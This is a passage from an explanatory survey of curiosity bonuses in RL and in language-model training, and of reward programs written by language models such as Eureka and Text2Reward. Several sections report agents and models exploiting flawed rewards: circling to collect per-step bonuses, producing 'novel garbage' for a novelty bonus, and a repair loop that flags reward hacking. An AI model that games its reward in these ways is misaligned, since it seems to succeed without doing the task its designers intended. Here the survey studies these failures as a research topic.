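A schedule set each reward's weight at five points in training, with straight lines in between, for a total of 15 numbers. The search started with a group of 12 schedules, trained a new agent with each, and scored the agents on the task reward alone. It used the scores to propose new schedules and repeated this for 15 generations. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba compared four such search algorithms, then trained ten agents with the best schedule from each. The table shows their average task returns on two small grid tasks, next to those of schedules set by hand:

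| Schedule | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No added reward | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Evolved with CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| Evolved with xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| Evolved with DE | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| Evolved with L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |
| Equal weights throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Agency, then novelty, then reactivity | 0 | 0 |
| Reactivity, then novelty, then agency | 0 | 0.628 |

All the evolved schedules gave novelty the largest weight at the start. The best one for DoorKey switched to rewarding closeness to the goal in the last third of training. This fits the idea that novelty is most useful early on, but the gains over no added reward are small compared with the variation between runs, and the study includes no significance tests. Three of the four searches did worse than no added reward on at least one task or beat it by less than 0.01. The search also used only one random seed, which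 was among the ten in the final test.

The zeros for hand-set schedules are weak evidence that every fixed weight fails. The agency and reactivity rewards never fade, and both stop when the episode ends, so the agents may have learned to keep moving near the goal without finishing. The study did not test novelty on its own, which would have helped to check this. It also fixed the overall scale of the added rewards at 0.003. On KeyCorridor, CMA-ES and xNES found the same relative weights over time, but their agents' average returns were 0.902 and 0.755. The absolute weights could still differ, so the gap may reflect the total size of the added reward, or it may be chance.

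## Do curiosity bonuses help in training language models?

Three curiosity bonuses each raised language models' accuracy on mathematics problems by about 2 to 4 percentage points in the studies that introduced them. When other researchers added novelty bonuses to similar training, scores fell slightly. All these experiments used fairly small models, with at most about 8 billion weights, so the effect on the largest models is unknown.

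### Training on checked answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether a language model's answer is right. For a mathematics problem, it compares the model's final answer with the known correct answer. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the better ones more likely.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes language model training in the usual terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the problem plus the text so far. An action is the next token, a word or part of a word, which is added to the text to form the next state. The task provides a reward, but it is sparse, typically zero until the answer is complete. Still, a pretrained model can often solve some of the problems from the outset, unlike an agent that starts by acting at random.

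A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the answers to the same problem. Each answer's advantage is

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

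The answers also tend to become more alike. Researchers track this with pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) extended a GRPO run from 120 to 260 steps. The average accuracy of single answers on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 40.5% to 41.0%, but average pass@k fell from 65.8% to 61.6%. A novelty bonus is meant to keep the model trying different approaches.

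### What counts as new in a text

Almost every long answer is new when compared word for word, so a plain table of visits is as useless here as it is for game screens. Prediction error also needs rethinking, because a forward model like ICM's would have nothing to learn. The next state is always the current text plus the chosen token.

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists several alternatives researchers have tried. The simplest is an entropy bonus on the choice of the next token. Others reward final answers that the model has rarely given, or use RND's prediction error on whole answers. Another method converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and rewards answers whose embeddings are far from those of earlier answers.

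The model's own hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it writes, can serve the same purpose. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) averages them over an answer's tokens and uses a formula much like E3B's to compare each answer with the other answers to the same prompt.

### Curiosity from the model's own uncertainty

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried ordinary counts, grouping the answers' embeddings by hash code as earlier researchers had done with states. Most answers fell into the same or neighbouring codes, so the counts were little help in identifying new lines of reasoning.

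Their method, Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE), uses the model's uncertainty instead. One version measures how unlikely the model considered its own answer:

bonus = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

Here T is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 earns about 1.50, while one with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 earns about 0.11. Dai and colleagues call this the perplexity bonus, after a standard measure of how surprising a text is. They add it to the task reward r as follows:

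total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × bonus)

The factor α scales the bonus, κ limits it to a fraction of the task reward, and the weight ω falls during training. With κ = 2 and ω = 1, the bonus can raise the total for a wrong answer with a reward of −1 to at most −0.5.

Both correct and wrong answers can earn this bonus. It favours correct answers that the model gave a low probability, and leaves the largest penalty on wrong answers that the model gave a high probability. An entropy bonus does not make this distinction, because it depends on the probabilities of all possible next tokens and is the same whichever token the model picks.

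The second version works with PPO, which trains a critic to forecast the reward from a partial answer. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several outputs and trained each on a different random part of the data. The bonus is the standard deviation of these outputs, so it rewards disagreement, much as a bonus from an ensemble of forward models does. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that this disagreement estimates a count-like bonus. They added the standard deviation bonus to the advantage at each token, again with a cap and a falling weight.

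### Counting with coin flips

Zhang and colleagues' method, MERCI, estimates counts without hash codes. It trains a second copy of the language model with a small extra network attached. Each time a state comes up, the program flips 20 coins, records them as 1 or −1, and trains the network to predict the results. Because the flips are random, the network's predictions are most accurate when it outputs the average of all the flips recorded for that state.

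The square of this average gives an estimate of the visit count. After one visit, the average is the flip itself, so its square is 1. After n visits, the expected square is 1/n, so a state seen 100 times gives about 0.01. Using 20 coins makes the estimate steadier, and similar states get similar estimates because they pass through the same network.

Zhang and colleagues treat 1/n as the variance of the model's estimate of the reward at that state. There is no uncertainty about which state comes next, so they add the variances along the answer and take the square root at the end. For 100 tokens with a variance of 1 each, this gives √100 = 10. Taking the square root at each token first would give 100, which greatly overstates the uncertainty of long answers. The final formula also divides by the answer's length l:

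B = √[(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …) / l]

The program sums over only the 30% of tokens with the highest uncertainty, leaving out isolated tokens and text unrelated to solving the problem.

It then compares B across the group. Let E be the number of standard deviations by which an answer's B exceeds the group average, or zero if it is below average. The new advantage is

min(A + γE, (1 + α)A) if A is zero or positive

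min(A + γE, (1 − α)A) if A is negative

With γ = 0.4, the largest weight used with GRPO, and α = 0.5, the cap reduces the bonus from 0.8 to 0.5 when E = 2 and A is 1 or −1. A correct answer with A = 1 therefore ends up at 1.5 instead of 1.8, and a wrong answer with A = −1 ends up at −0.5 instead of −0.2. When all the answers are correct or all are wrong, A is zero and the cap removes the bonus.

### Paying only for new correct answers

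*ExTra*, by Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), gives wrong answers no bonus at all. A correct answer earns

bonus = 1 − highest similarity to another correct answer

The similarity measures how close the answer's embedding is to those of up to six recent correct answers to the same problem and of the other correct answers in its group. It is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. A correct answer with a similarity of 0.9 to an earlier one earns only 0.1.

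The program adds this bonus to the advantage after GRPO has normalised the rewards. The order matters because normalising can magnify small differences between bonuses. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct and earn bonuses of 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.10. If the program added these to the rewards first, GRPO would turn them into advantages of −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, and three correct answers would become less likely because of a difference of 0.08. When the program adds the bonuses afterwards with a weight of 1, the advantages are 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.10.

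If every attempt in the group is wrong, the bonus gives no guidance. For such problems, *ExTra* has a second mechanism, which doesn't use a curiosity bonus. It starts new attempts from the part of an earlier attempt that the model wrote with the least average uncertainty about its next token. Like Go-Explore, it returns to a promising place before exploring further.

### Gains over the same training without a bonus

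The table shows averages over several sets of mathematics problems, except where noted. The rows use different models and problem sets, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| Bonus | Model and algorithm | Accuracy (%) | pass@k (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDE, perplexity | Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO | 48.2 → 50.6 | 41.9 → 48.5 (k = 16, AIME 2024 only) |
| CDE, critic with 16 outputs | Qwen3-4B-Base, PPO | 46.5 → 48.6 | 36.0 → 41.9 (k = 16, AIME 2024 only) |
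| MERCI | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 40.5 → 42.2 | 65.8 → 67.4 (k = 8 to 256) |
| MERCI | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 42.2 → 44.9 | 66.9 → 69.0 (k = 8 to 256) |
| ExTra, novelty bonus only | Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 47.1 → 51.1 | 66.4 → 70.6 (k = 16) |

DAPO is a modified form of GRPO. Among other changes, it gives unlikely tokens more room to gain probability and keeps sampling until a problem has both correct and wrong answers.

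AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, has only 30 problems each year, so the perplexity bonus's gain of 6.6 points at pass@16 amounts to two problems. With restarts included, *ExTra* reached 52.0% accuracy and 73.2% at pass@16. On a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, the full method beat GRPO by only 1.0 points in accuracy and 2.6 points at pass@16.

The MERCI results include the largest numbers of attempts per problem. With 256 attempts, the bonus raised GRPO's score on AIME 2025 from 50% to 60%, which is three more problems solved. Pass@k fell slightly on three of the other five problem sets.

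Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. On Spider, a test set from outside the training data, MERCI raised GRPO's accuracy with a single answer from 74.7% to 78.0%. With 16 answers, GRPO alone lowered the model's score from 94.6% to 82.9%, and adding MERCI's bonus raised it to 85.6%, recovering less than a quarter of the loss.

### When the bonus misleads the model

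A model can get a novelty bonus for writing nonsense, since incoherent text is unlike what it usually produces. In MERCI's mathematics experiments, uncertainty was high for new lines of reasoning, but also for Python code that the model wrote out with outputs even though it couldn't run code. Without the filter for irrelevant text, accuracy fell to 38.9% and pass@k to 63.8%, both below plain GRPO. Giving the bonus only to correct answers is a simpler safeguard. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, report that training became unstable when they gave the bonus to every answer, because the model could raise its reward with "novel garbage".

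The bonus can also encourage coherent answers that are wrong in new ways. CDE's cap keeps a wrong answer's reward below that of a correct one, but it helps less when every answer in the group is wrong. CDE adds the perplexity bonus to the reward itself, so GRPO's normalisation can turn a small difference between four wrong answers into an advantage of 1.73 for the most unusual one. MERCI's cap and *ExTra*'s restriction to correct answers both prevent this. With these limits, the two bonuses mainly encourage varied answers to problems the model can already sometimes solve. They can't help it find its first correct answer to a problem, which was the original reason for adding curiosity bonuses to sparse rewards.

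Even a bonus restricted to correct answers can be too large. With *ExTra*'s restarts but no bonus, accuracy was 48.0%. A bonus weight of 1 raised it to 52.0%, while a weight of 5 lowered it to 41.6% and cut pass@16 from 65.2% to 60.9%.

Fading the bonus during training is another safeguard. CDE's perplexity bonus gave no average gain over GRPO when its weight stayed constant. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early on and then dropped it abruptly. In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, the agent's score collapsed as PIES faded its bonus. A pretrained language model may depend less on the bonus because it can already find many of the rewards without it.

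Finally, the model may earn the bonus by rewording the same solution. Hu and colleagues tested this by replacing embeddings with a bonus for unusual four-token sequences. Accuracy was only 1 point lower, but pass@16 was 5 points lower, which suggests that different wording did not always mean a different approach. But embeddings were slower, adding about 200 seconds to each training step compared with about 37 for the token sequences.

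Hu and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for answers to which it assigned low probability, which is close to CDE's perplexity bonus. This raised accuracy from 48.0% to 49.4% and pass@16 from 65.2% to 67.9%. The result is modest outside support for the idea behind CDE, though they were testing this reward as an alternative to their own bonus.

### Comparisons by other researchers

Punjwani and Goldblum added an RND bonus to DAPO and gave it only for correct answers. They tested two Qwen3 models and a Ministral model on five sets of mathematics problems. For all three models, accuracy was about half a point lower than with plain DAPO, and pass@k was lower at every k they tested up to 64. Changing the bonus's weight between 0.25 and 2 did not eliminate these drops. The bonus did make the answers more varied in wording and in their final results, but this did not help the models solve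 more problems.

The bonus also lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions to modestly below their level before training. Punjwani and Goldblum argue that this happened because the checker covers only mathematics, so the task reward cannot detect or repair damage to the model's other abilities.

This result conflicts with *ExTra*'s gains, even though both bonuses reward only correct answers. One possible reason is that DAPO discards groups in which every answer is correct, and in those groups *ExTra*'s bonus provides the only training signal. The two bonuses also measure novelty differently, and Punjwani and Goldblum added theirs to the reward instead of to the normalised advantage. No experiment has distinguished between these possible explanations.

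Punjwani and Goldblum also proposed training a separate copy of the model with the bonus to collect solutions. The final model learns from the short, correct ones, then trains on the task reward alone. On Qwen3-1.7B, one round of this method reached 48.9% accuracy, compared with 45.6% for DAPO with the same number of reinforcement learning steps, and raised pass@64 from 74.6% to 77.8%. A novelty bonus may therefore be more useful for collecting examples than for training the final model. But some of the gain could come from training on short, correct solutions, however the model found them.

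Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) provide a more neutral test in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, since they were not proposing a new bonus. They trained a model with a search tool and, in one version, added 0.1 to the reward when it retrieved a set of pages that was new in the current training batch. On 100 questions that needed two linked searches, with 64 attempts at each, the model solved 77 before training, 81 after plain GRPO and 78 after GRPO with the bonus. The three-question gap between the GRPO versions is too small to show that the bonus did harm, but there is no sign of a benefit.

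Evidence on entropy bonuses is mixed. In *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (2025), an entropy bonus barely changed a 4-billion-weight model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, but raised pass@32 from 85.2% to 92.6%. The test is multiple-choice, so a model that varies its guesses is more likely to hit the right option in 32 tries. *Rebellious Student* (2026) used AIME problems, whose answers are much harder to guess, and allowed up to 256 attempts per problem. The entropy bonus did about as well as plain GRPO on these problems. DIVER, which rewards differences in meaning between whole answers, did slightly better, mostly when the model had many attempts. Both papers used these methods as baselines for their own.

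### Confidence as the only reward

A model can also be trained without a checker by rewarding self-certainty, its confidence in what it writes. One simple measure is the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, which is CDE's perplexity bonus with the sign reversed. Like a curiosity bonus, it is computed from the model's own output, but it gives higher rewards to familiar text than to new text. There is no task reward to shape, as in training on curiosity alone.

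With this reward alone, a wrong answer the model is confident in gets a higher reward than a correct answer it is unsure of. If the model gives each token of a wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and each token of a correct one 0.5, the rewards are about −0.11 and −0.69. Training then makes the wrong answer more likely. The method can improve accuracy only while the model's confident answers tend to be correct.

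Dai and colleagues' experiments give a reason to doubt that this would last. Early in plain GRPO training, the model was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, but the gap shrank and eventually disappeared. The gap persisted when they added the perplexity bonus. They trained with a checker throughout, so the experiments do not test self-certainty training directly. But without a checker, nothing in the reward would penalise a confident mistake.

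## How is a reward function generated from scratch?

A language model can write a task reward as a short program, and training an agent on that program shows how good the reward is. Eureka, the best-known method, repeats a cycle in which the model writes a batch of programs, an agent trains on each, and the model revises the best one based on the results. On simulated robot tasks, these rewards have often matched or beaten ones written by experts. Single attempts are much less reliable, and Eureka still needs a separate score to measure whether a trained agent has done the task.

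### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguished the reward an agent learns from and the fitness measure by which a designer judges the agent. Given a learning method, a set of environments and a set of possible rewards, the designer's problem is to choose the reward that leads to the highest expected fitness. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, write the problem as

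r* = the reward r that maximises F(L(r))

where L(r) is the agent that results from training on r, and F is its fitness.

The fitness measure can be a poor reward to learn from, though it may seem the obvious choice. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lived in a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for each step it was not hungry, and eating stopped its hunger for one step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

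The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. They measured fitness over a lifetime of 75,000 steps, including the time the agent spent learning. The best reward was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent lost an extra 0.04 per step when it was also thirsty, although the fitness measure ignored thirst. Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone also penalized thirst. The size of the penalty mattered too, because some reward functions made quenching thirst so attractive that fitness suffered.

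With unlimited experience, the agent could have learned from its failed attempts to eat that drinking was useful. The penalty probably helped because it gave the agent immediate feedback in a limited lifetime. The best reward therefore depends on how the agent learns and how long it has to learn, as well as on what the designer wants.

### Older ways to obtain a reward

Most designers write rewards by hand and adjust them by trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported working this way and 89% said their rewards were suboptimal. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward from demonstrations of the task, and preference learning fits one to people's judgements of which behaviour is better. According to *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao et al., 2023), both still take considerable human effort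 or data, and the resulting neural networks are hard to interpret and don't generalise beyond their training data. *DrS* (2024) learns a reward from related tasks, using signals that show when the agent has succeeded or completed a stage of a task, such as picking up a key.

### A reward written as a program

For the key-and-door task, a language model might write something like this invented example:

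```python
def reward(state, memory):
    total = 0.0
    target = "door" if state.has_key else "key"
    steps = state.steps_to[target]

    # Progress
    if steps < memory.closest[target]:
        total += 0.01 * (memory.closest[target] - steps)
        memory.closest[target] = steps

    # Key
    if state.has_key and not memory.key_rewarded:
        total += 0.2
        memory.key_rewarded = True

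    # Door
    if state.door_open:
        total += 1.0

    return total
```

The memory resets at the start of each episode. It then holds the walking distances from the starting position to the key and from the key to the door.

- **Progress:** The agent earns 0.01 for each step closer to its current target than it has been before in the episode. The target is the key until the agent has it, and then the door. Walking back and forth earns nothing because only a new shortest distance counts.
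- **Key:** The agent earns 0.2 when it picks up the key. The memory ensures that this happens only once per episode.
- **Door:** The agent earns 1 for opening the door, which ends the episode.

If the key is 6 steps from the start and the door is 10 steps from the key, a successful agent earns 0.16 for progress, 0.2 for the key and 1 for the door, for a total of 1.36 before discounting. An agent that never opens the door can earn at most 0.36.

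Suppose the program mistakenly gave 0.02 for every step on which the agent held the key. An agent that picked up the key on the 7th step of a 100-step episode and then did nothing would earn almost 1.9 from this term, more than the reward for the door.

### Eureka

Eureka searches for a good reward program as follows:

1. The designer gives a language model, GPT-4 in the original tests, a description of the task. The model also receives the parts of the simulator's code that define the agent's state and actions, but not any existing reward.
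2. The model writes 16 reward programs. Each returns the value of its separate terms as well as the total.
3. A new agent trains on each program that runs, and the fitness measure scores the trained agents.
4. The system summarises how training went with the best program. It lists the value of every term, and the fitness, at several points during training.
5. The model receives the best program and this summary, then writes 16 revised programs.

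Each search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches per task, for a total of 400 programs.

Writing programs in batches protects the search against faulty code. If half of all programs failed to run, the chance that all 16 in a batch failed would be about 1 in 65,000. In every environment tested, at least one program in the first batch ran.

The summary helps the model work out what to change. In the key-and-door task, the success rate might be zero throughout training. If the progress term rose while the key term stayed at zero, the model could infer that the agent was reaching the key without picking it up. When Ma and colleagues removed the values of the separate terms from the summary, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

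Revising programs also helped more than writing more of them. Two rounds of 16 programs produced better rewards than one round of 32. In one example, the model revised a reward for turning an object in a robot hand by changing a constant, rescaling the term for the distance between the fingers and the object, and adding a penalty for fast spinning.

The main tests covered 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. Nine were standard tasks from the Isaac Gym simulator, such as walking and flying, and 20 required a pair of robot hands to manipulate objects. Ma and colleagues compared the generated rewards with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. For the Isaac tasks, they used a normalised score:

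(generated − sparse) / |expert − sparse|

Here each word stands for the fitness of an agent trained on that reward, and "sparse" means training on the fitness measure itself. If agents reach a fitness of 2 with the sparse reward, 6 with the expert's and 8 with the generated one, the score is (8 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 1.5.

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed the experts on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, because in their detailed results they report that Eureka matched or exceeded the experts on 24 of 29 tasks (all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks).

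The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the expert rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage, but Eureka chose its programs using the same fitness measure that decided the comparison. The results therefore show what a large automated search can achieve, not how good a language model's first attempt is. Starting the search from an expert's reward worked better than either Eureka alone or the expert's reward alone on the tasks where Ma and colleagues tried it.

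Eureka also helped a simulated hand learn to spin a pen, but the reward was not enough by itself. The agent first had to learn to turn the pen to random positions, then continue training on the spinning sequence. An agent trained on spinning from the start could not complete a single cycle.

### Text2Reward

Text2Reward, which appeared at about the same time, relies on human feedback instead of a large automated search. The model receives an instruction, a compact description of the environment written as Python classes, and a list of useful functions. The model may also receive a verified reward program for a similar task. The system runs the new program and sends any error messages back to the model so it can correct the code. This step reduced the share of faulty programs from 10% to almost zero.

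After an agent trains on the reward, a person watches videos of the agent and describes what should change. For example, someone who asked a robot to open a cabinet might add that it should use the handle, because pulling the edge of the door could cause damage. The model then revises the program.

Xie and colleagues report that the generated rewards were similar to or better than expert rewards on 13 of 17 robot manipulation tasks. Agents also learned six movements for which no expert reward existed, including a backflip, with success rates of 94% to 100% as judged by the researchers from videos. When a robot arm had to stack one cube on another, two rounds of feedback on one generated reward raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100%. Feedback helped less when the first reward program was poor.

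Eureka can evaluate hundreds of reward programs without human supervision, but it needs a numerical fitness measure and a fast simulator. Text2Reward can use a person's judgement without a formula for it, but someone has to give feedback after each round of training.

### Separating the terms from their weights

Eureka's language model chooses both the terms of a reward function and their weights. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* that it chose the weights poorly. In their tests, Eureka's results got worse during the search on 23% of the Isaac tasks. In three-quarters of these cases, the model had changed only the weights, and sometimes it kept switching between the same few settings.

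Their method leaves the numbers to Bayesian optimisation, a procedure that predicts from past trials which settings are worth trying next. The language model writes several rewards, and the system scores how unusual each term is:

uncertainty = 1 − share of the rewards that contain a nearly identical term

A term that appears in 12 of 16 rewards gets a rarity score of 0.25, and one that appears only once gets about 0.94. The system discards duplicate rewards before training any agents. It then runs more trials on rewards with unusual terms, because these may contain useful ideas that need careful tuning. Finally, the language model uses the results to revise the terms.

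Yang and colleagues tested this on Eureka's 29 tasks and six others from ManiSkill2, a set of robot manipulation tasks. All the automated methods used the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, and the scores come from equal numbers of training runs:

| Method | Isaac, normalised score | Two-handed tasks, success | ManiSkill2, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reward | 1.00 | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| Text2Reward | 1.55 | 45.2% | 55.4% |
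| Eureka | 1.61 | 46.6% | 44.9% |
| Uncertainty-aware process | 3.42 | 67.5% | 79.2% |

The new method also reached its best rewards with fewer training runs than Eureka, from 28% fewer on the two-handed tasks to 67% fewer on ManiSkill2. The success rates are easier to interpret than the Isaac average, because one task can inflate that average if the expert's reward performs only slightly better than the sparse reward.

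In *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Mo (2026) uses a similar uncertainty score but tunes each reward term separately before combining them. For a walking robot, these terms might be speed, stability and smoothness. Separate tuning makes each search smaller, but the terms can conflict. A robot that stands still may be stable and smooth, so the final weights still have to balance those terms against speed.

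Other systems divide the task into stages. Text2Reward can write a reward for each step of a plan made by a language model. Cardenoso and Caarls describe VLM-CaR, which uses images of the starting point and the goal to write a program for each subtask. It then checks and corrects the programs before using them as rewards. For the key-and-door task, the stages would be getting the key and opening the door. Dividing the task makes each reward simpler to write, but a mistake in the plan could train the agent on the wrong steps.

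### How generated rewards fail

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong when a model writes a reward in one attempt. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, write reward programs for nine grid tasks and four simulated robot tasks, and repeated most experiments with ten random seeds. In the grid tasks, the programs added bonuses to an existing sparse reward, so this was shaping, but the model had to write the code from a description, much as it does in Eureka.

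The researchers classified 49 programs that had gone through revision:

- **Reward flooding (23 programs):** The agent could collect small rewards at every step, and these drowned out the reward for finishing. One DoorKey program gave 0.02 for each forward step. The agent walked in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, a lasting bonus of that size outweighs a goal worth 1.
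- **Misread variables or interfaces (17 programs):** The program misinterpreted the environment's code. For example, the grid tasks number their actions so that 0 means "turn left" and 2 means "move forward", but a program might treat these numbers as directions of travel. Other programs used variables that did not exist.
- **Other or mixed problems (9 programs):** These included one program whose bonuses were too small to guide the agent.

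These counts don't measure how often generated rewards fail, because the sample included only programs that the system had selected for revision. The researchers also assigned the labels themselves. A second language model's labels matched theirs on 35 of the 49.

To repair a reward, Wang and colleagues first trained an agent on it for a trial of 500 episodes. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%, the system sent the language model a warning that the agent was probably collecting bonuses without solving the task. If the average reward was below 0.1 and the success rate was below 10%, the warning was that the bonuses were too weak. The model also received the old reward program, the trial results and a list of common mistakes. After up to three revisions, they trained a new agent on the final program for 3,000 episodes.

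The table shows success rates on two grid tasks, including tests of which parts of the repair mattered:

| Reward | DoorKey, 8 × 8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse task reward only | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| One generated program | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised using only the trial results | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revised using results and the list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Full repair, including warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
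| Best of three independent programs | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Written by hand | 100.0% | 29.2% |

Asking the model to try again was not enough, but telling it about common mistakes helped a lot. The study doesn't establish that adding warnings to the list helped further, because the differences between those two versions could be due to chance. The full repair's lead over choosing the best of three programs could also be due to chance.

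The KeyCorridor result is particularly uncertain. One of the ten runs reached only 19%, and a separate set of five runs with the same method averaged 55.2%. In a smaller test, removing the warning about unearned bonuses raised success from 71% to 100%, which suggests that false warnings had led the model to make good rewards worse.

A DoorKey example shows that improvements can be hard to explain. The first program gave the agent 0.01 for every step on which it held the key before opening the door. The final program removed this reward, increased the bonus for opening the door and penalised the agent for standing still too long. Success rose from 29% in the first trial to 99% after full training. Wang and colleagues also credit code that tracks how far the agent has moved across the grid, but the final program only records this distance without rewarding it, so that code cannot have guided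 the agent.

Generated rewards did not help on every task. Agents could already solve a small version of DoorKey 99.8% of the time, and adding a single generated program lowered average success to 85.3%. In FourRooms, where the agent searches several rooms for a goal, every added reward led to worse results than the sparse reward alone. Success on three other grid tasks stayed below 10% with every method.

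### The need for a fitness measure

The repair detects flooding by comparing reward with success, so it needs a reliable measure of success. When Wang and colleagues applied the same checks to running and hopping robots, the recorded success rate was always zero, because these tasks have no point at which the agent has succeeded. The system therefore reported reward hacking after every trial, and the model responded by removing useful terms.

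Eureka has the same dependence. It can search for a reward that raises the fitness measure, but as Cardenoso and Caarls point out, it cannot define good performance. In the benchmark tasks, someone had already written a fitness measure. If that measure leaves out something the designer cares about, Eureka's search does not select for it.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a fitness measure may be missing or may not fully match what people want. They replaced the automatic summaries with a person's written comments and trained a simulated humanoid to run. It ran slightly slower than a humanoid trained with the best original Eureka reward, but its gait was safer and more stable, as the comments had asked. Most of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred it.

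Cardenoso and Caarls try to remove the need for a ready-made performance measure. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from written descriptions of the environment and the goal. One part writes reward programs and trains agents on them. Another creates performance measures from the goal and the agents' recorded behaviour, then uses them to rank the programs. The researchers report results comparable to or better than Eureka's, but they found that the average program failed and that it took several searches to find a good one.

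This saves the designer from writing a formula, but the system can still misinterpret the goal. In Text2Reward, a four-legged robot instructed to lie down lay upside down, and a person had to correct it. In LEARN-Opt, a single misunderstanding could affect both the reward and the measure used to evaluate it. If the model took "get to the door" to mean standing beside it, an agent that never opened the door could receive a perfect score.

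## How does a curiosity bonus differ from a generated reward, and how are the two combined?

A curiosity bonus helps an agent find out what earns the task reward, while a generated reward specifies what the agent should achieve. Designers combine them by adding a bonus to a generated reward, or by using a language model to direct exploration. In some tests, a combination has succeeded where each part alone failed, but the researchers often changed other parts of the training too.

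### One agent, four rewards

Suppose a designer asks a language model to write a reward for the key-and-door grid, and the resulting program treats "get to the door" as standing in front of it. The program gives 1 the first time the agent reaches that square in an episode and nothing for opening the door. The designer could train the agent on this reward or on the sparse task reward, which is 1 for opening the door, and could add a count bonus to either.

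With the sparse reward alone, the agent can't learn anything until it opens the door by accident, and training may end before that happens. Once the agent has succeeded often enough, it keeps taking the shortest route.

An agent trained on the sparse reward plus a count bonus finds the key and opens the door while looking for new states. It may take detours or delay opening the door until the bonus fades. After that, the task reward continues to reinforce opening the door.

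With the generated reward alone, the agent goes to the door without the key, because picking up the key earns no reward. More training only makes it reach the door faster. If the program had correctly rewarded both the key and the door, the agent could have learned the whole task much sooner than by random search.

With the generated reward and a count bonus, the agent may well open the door at some point, since an open door is a new state. But it gets no more reward for this than for reaching any other new state. Once the bonus fades, no reward reinforces opening the door, so the agent goes back to standing in front of it.

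A bonus is more useful when the generated reward has the right goal but guides the agent badly. For example, if the program also rewards getting closer to the key in a straight line, the agent may get stuck behind a wall. A bonus for visiting new squares gives it an incentive to go around.

| | Curiosity bonus | Generated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs needed | The agent's own experience | A description of the task, usually details of the environment, and a way to check the result |
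| Knowledge of the task | Little or none, apart from the designer's choice of features | The goal, and often the steps towards it |
| Change during training | Shrinks as situations become familiar | Usually fixed while one agent trains, then revised for the next |
| Result of maximising it fully | A search for novelty that includes the task only while the task is new | The task if the reward is right, and otherwise whatever earns the most |
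| Typical failure | Noise, irrelevant novelty or dawdling | Collecting small rewards without finishing, or a misread goal |
| Proper test | The task score of the same learner with and without the bonus | The fitness of an agent trained on the generated reward alone |

### Removing the task reward

Training an agent on an added reward alone is the clearest way to tell what that reward encourages. An agent trained only on a correct generated reward should still learn to open the door, but one trained only on a lifelong count bonus opens it for a while and then has no reason to do it again, much like the Montezuma's Revenge agents that picked up keys but didn't keep their scores high.

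In many games, players see new things as they make progress, so an agent trained on curiosity alone can score well. A high score without the task reward therefore doesn't prove that the added reward describes the task. A stricter test is to change the goal and keep the environment the same. A count bonus doesn't take the goal as an input, so it would encourage the same behaviour for both goals.

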